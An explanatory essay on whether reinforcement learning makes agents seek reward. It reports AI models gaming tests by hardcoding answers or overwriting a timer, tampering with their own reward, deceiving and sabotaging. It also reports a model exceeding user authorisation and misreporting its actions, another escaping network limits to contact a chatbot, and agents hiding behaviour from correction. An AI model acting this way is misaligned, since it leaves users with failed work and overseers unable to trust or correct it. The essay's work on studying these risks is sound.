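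Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press changes the network so that whatever led to the action becomes more likely in similar situations. Because the network was processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no obvious reason to press the button itself, because its training has not strengthened any interest in the button.

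Turner argues that training selects for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward itself, so selecting agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek it. If the agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Langosco and colleagues found the same ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level, and Turner's argument adds reward itself as another thing the agent might have learned to seek.

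Turner also concludes that designers should think of a reward function as a tool for shaping the agent, not as a statement of what is good, and should ask what behaviour a schedule of rewards will build. Reward shaping supports this view, because a designer who adds a bonus for progress doesn't value progress for its own sake. But the two views are compatible. A designer still needs some statement of the task to judge the finished agent, and the recommendation to define one reward for the task and another for learning separates judging the agent from training it.

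### Rewards that the agent never encounters

Exploration is central to this argument. Proofs that an algorithm finds the best policy generally assume that it takes every state and action into account. Under that assumption, a large reward anywhere in the environment eventually affects behaviour everywhere else. Turner gives the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that calculated the value of every state would send the learner to get it.

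Real agents don't try every possible action, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself. A reward that the agent never encounters, like the one at the end of the corridor, cannot shape its behaviour, so an agent that has never interfered with its reward has not learned how much reward it could get by doing so. Poor exploration makes it harder for an agent to find a distant goal that the designer intended, but it also protects against the agent finding a distant reward that the designer wants it to avoid.

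How much protection this offers depends on how often the agent does the unwanted thing by chance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. A trick a model tries once in 100,000 answers would appear about 53 times in a run that size. If the trick worked on a question where every other answer in the group failed, the answer that used it would receive the largest advantage the group allows. Researchers reported in 2026 that language models can influence their own training through what they explore.

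The claim that training strengthens only what the agent has tried also has exceptions. Hindsight replay and reward machines let an agent learn from rewards it didn't receive. An agent that plans with a model of its environment can choose an action it has never taken if the model predicts a good result. Turner later added a note limiting the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, such as Proximal Policy Optimization, which learn without such a model. A further correction withdrew the general statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it.

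### Objections to the claim

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to design safe aims for reinforcement learning agents, agrees with much of this. Turner quotes Byrnes's earlier remark that even experts sometimes talk loosely as if such agents planned to maximise future reward. But in discussing the essay, Byrnes preferred a weaker conclusion, that an agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward. After a few early successes, it might come to value completing the task, the reward, or both to different degrees, and it is hard to predict which.

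Byrnes also argued that an agent that values the task and understands its own training may deliberately avoid exploring situations where it would be rewarded for something other than the task, as many people avoid an addictive drug because they know that trying it would change what they want. The agent would then keep its current goals, but Byrnes didn't present this as reassuring, since an agent could also keep goals that its designers would want to correct.

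Another participant in that discussion objected that incomplete exploration keeps an agent pursuing the intended task only if the reward matches the task almost perfectly in everything the agent does try. Suppose a person rates a cleaning robot's work after each of 100 jobs. In 95 of them, the robot can clean the room properly. In the other 5 it can't, but it can make the room look clean by pushing the rubbish under the sofa. A robot that aims for clean rooms gets 95 good ratings, and one that aims for good ratings gets 100. Once the robot has pushed rubbish under a sofa a few times, training favours aiming for good ratings. Small mismatches between reward and task are common when people supply the reward.

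Byrnes replied that training doesn't always produce the policy with slightly higher reward, because other features of the training algorithm can favour a different one. The cheese maze experiment supports this, since the agents kept going to the corner even though they sometimes lost reward by doing so. But it gives little reason to rely on such effects, because in that case they led the agents away from the goal the designers intended.

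The two sides also disagree about what we can learn from humans. Turner points out that evolution selected humans for the number of their descendants, yet humans care about food, friends and much else. Critics answer that human brains contain many mechanisms besides reinforcement learning, so human aims are poor evidence about what reward alone produces. Human evolution is a counterexample to the idea that selecting for something always produces an agent that seeks it, but we can't use it to predict what a particular training run will produce.

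### Language models that cheat on tests

By 2025, users had seen many language models cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the tests' expected answers directly into the code instead of solving the problem. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner argues that this cheating does not show that the models seek reward, because the term "reward hacking" covers two different things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the test. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that computes it. Nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming, which is consistent with the 2022 essay.

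Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as direct evidence. The researchers gradually encouraged a model towards modifying its own reward function, and it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This low rate counts only open tampering. A model can also choose an ordinary action because it expects a higher reward, which may look exactly like trying to do the task well. Turner concedes that nobody knows how to test for this reliably. Even if a model writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X", it could be talking loosely about success or repeating something it read in pretraining.

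Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, mainly because of pretraining. The original argument depended on an agent learning about reward late, after training had already given it other aims. Pretraining teaches a language model about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. A published result would refute this prediction if it showed a model that, without having been taught to do so, tampers with its reward and chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

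Turner's distinction is sound, but it may matter less to a user than to a theorist. One reply to the 2025 essay suggests that models such as OpenAI's o3 have learned to pursue "solving the task", where the task is whatever the tests check. This goal is closer to the reward than to what the user intended, and the models seem to pursue it in new ways that were never rewarded in training. Another reply describes a model that had to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. The user still has a slow program, whether we call the timer part of the reward or part of the world that the reward measures.

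Cheating may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat in programming environments could go on to deceive and sabotage, and strictly forbidding the cheating made this more likely.

Rewarding a model for cheating strengthens cheating, but cheating can also come from several broader tendencies, including a general disregard for instructions. If the prompt forbids cheating, the model can earn the reward only by disobeying, so training may strengthen disobedience as well.

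In inoculation prompting, developers use training prompts that openly request the unwanted behaviour, so a model that cheats is following instructions. They leave the request out when people use the model. Anthropic notes that other researchers have used the technique to reduce reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and to stop narrow training from causing wider misbehaviour. The technique is not yet dependable, because in Anthropic's experiments it was hard to predict which prompts would work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

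### Learning from experience with adaptable rewards

Reinforcement learning still supplies only part of what a language model can do, since most of the model's knowledge comes from human text. David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, argued in a 2025 book chapter that future agents will learn mainly from their own experience and surpass people as a result. The rewards would come from measurable events in the environment rather than from human judgements of each answer. For instance, an agent that helps someone get fit might receive a reward based on bodily measurements.

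A fixed measurement could easily be the wrong one, so Silver and Sutton want the reward to adapt to the user. Their description is brief, but Byrnes reads it as two learning processes, one inside the other. The agent maximises a reward such as

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

where each x is something the system can measure, such as body mass, a company's profits or the number of "likes" on a post. A second process adjusts the weights w according to whether the user is satisfied. If the user complains that the fitness programme is exhausting, the weights change and the agent learns to do something else. Silver and Sutton believe that this would let people steer a general-purpose agent towards whatever behaviour they want.

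Most designers already revise their rewards by trial and error, and the proposed system would catch many mistakes sooner by doing this continuously for each user. But Byrnes objects that it leaves the main problem unsolved. If every combination of measurements leads to harmful behaviour when a very capable agent maximises it, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. An agent that maximises fitness measurements might do best by forcing the user to exercise. If its reward also depends on the user expressing satisfaction, it might do best by forcing the user to express it.

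Goal misgeneralization adds a second difficulty because an agent that makes plans judges them by its learned estimates of value, before any reward arrives. Those estimates are least reliable for plans unlike any it has tried, and Silver and Sutton hope agents will find such plans. If a plan turns out badly, the reward will correct the estimate, but the correction may come too late if the plan involved an irreversible action, such as the agent copying itself outside its designers' control.

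Silver and Sutton's agents have an advantage over those in CoinRun, which stopped learning before the test. An agent that keeps learning would miss the coin, receive no reward and adjust. Byrnes accepts this except for irreversible actions and situations the agent deliberately avoids. He agrees that the usual cycle of watching an agent, changing its reward and training it again works well today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

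Limiting the reward to short periods, such as fitness over the next hour, would remove much of the incentive for elaborate schemes, but also the ability to plan over months, which is one of the proposal's main attractions. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function for such agents probably exists, because some people are both very capable and kind, but that nobody has found one.

Neither side has a decisive test. Byrnes gives examples, but no proof, that all the possible rewards are dangerous, and the claim concerns agents more capable than any that learn this way now. In their chapter, Silver and Sutton sketch a proposal but don't work out an algorithm. The burden of proof seems heavier on their proposal, though, because its safety depends on the user's feedback, which can correct only what the user notices.

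### A model that exceeded its instructions

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra indicates how difficult it still is to direct capable agents. The company had planned to launch the model in October for long tasks with little human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found the model tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them. It also sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

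The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. An agent that has learned to persist has to distinguish obstacles that the user wants it to get round, such as technical faults, from restrictions that the user wants it to respect.

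A different OpenAI model had crossed such a boundary a few days earlier. On 20 September, the model was supposed to work offline during training, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that a monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

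None of these reports attributes GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour to the design of its rewards. OpenAI still plans to investigate why the model became worse at staying within its limits.
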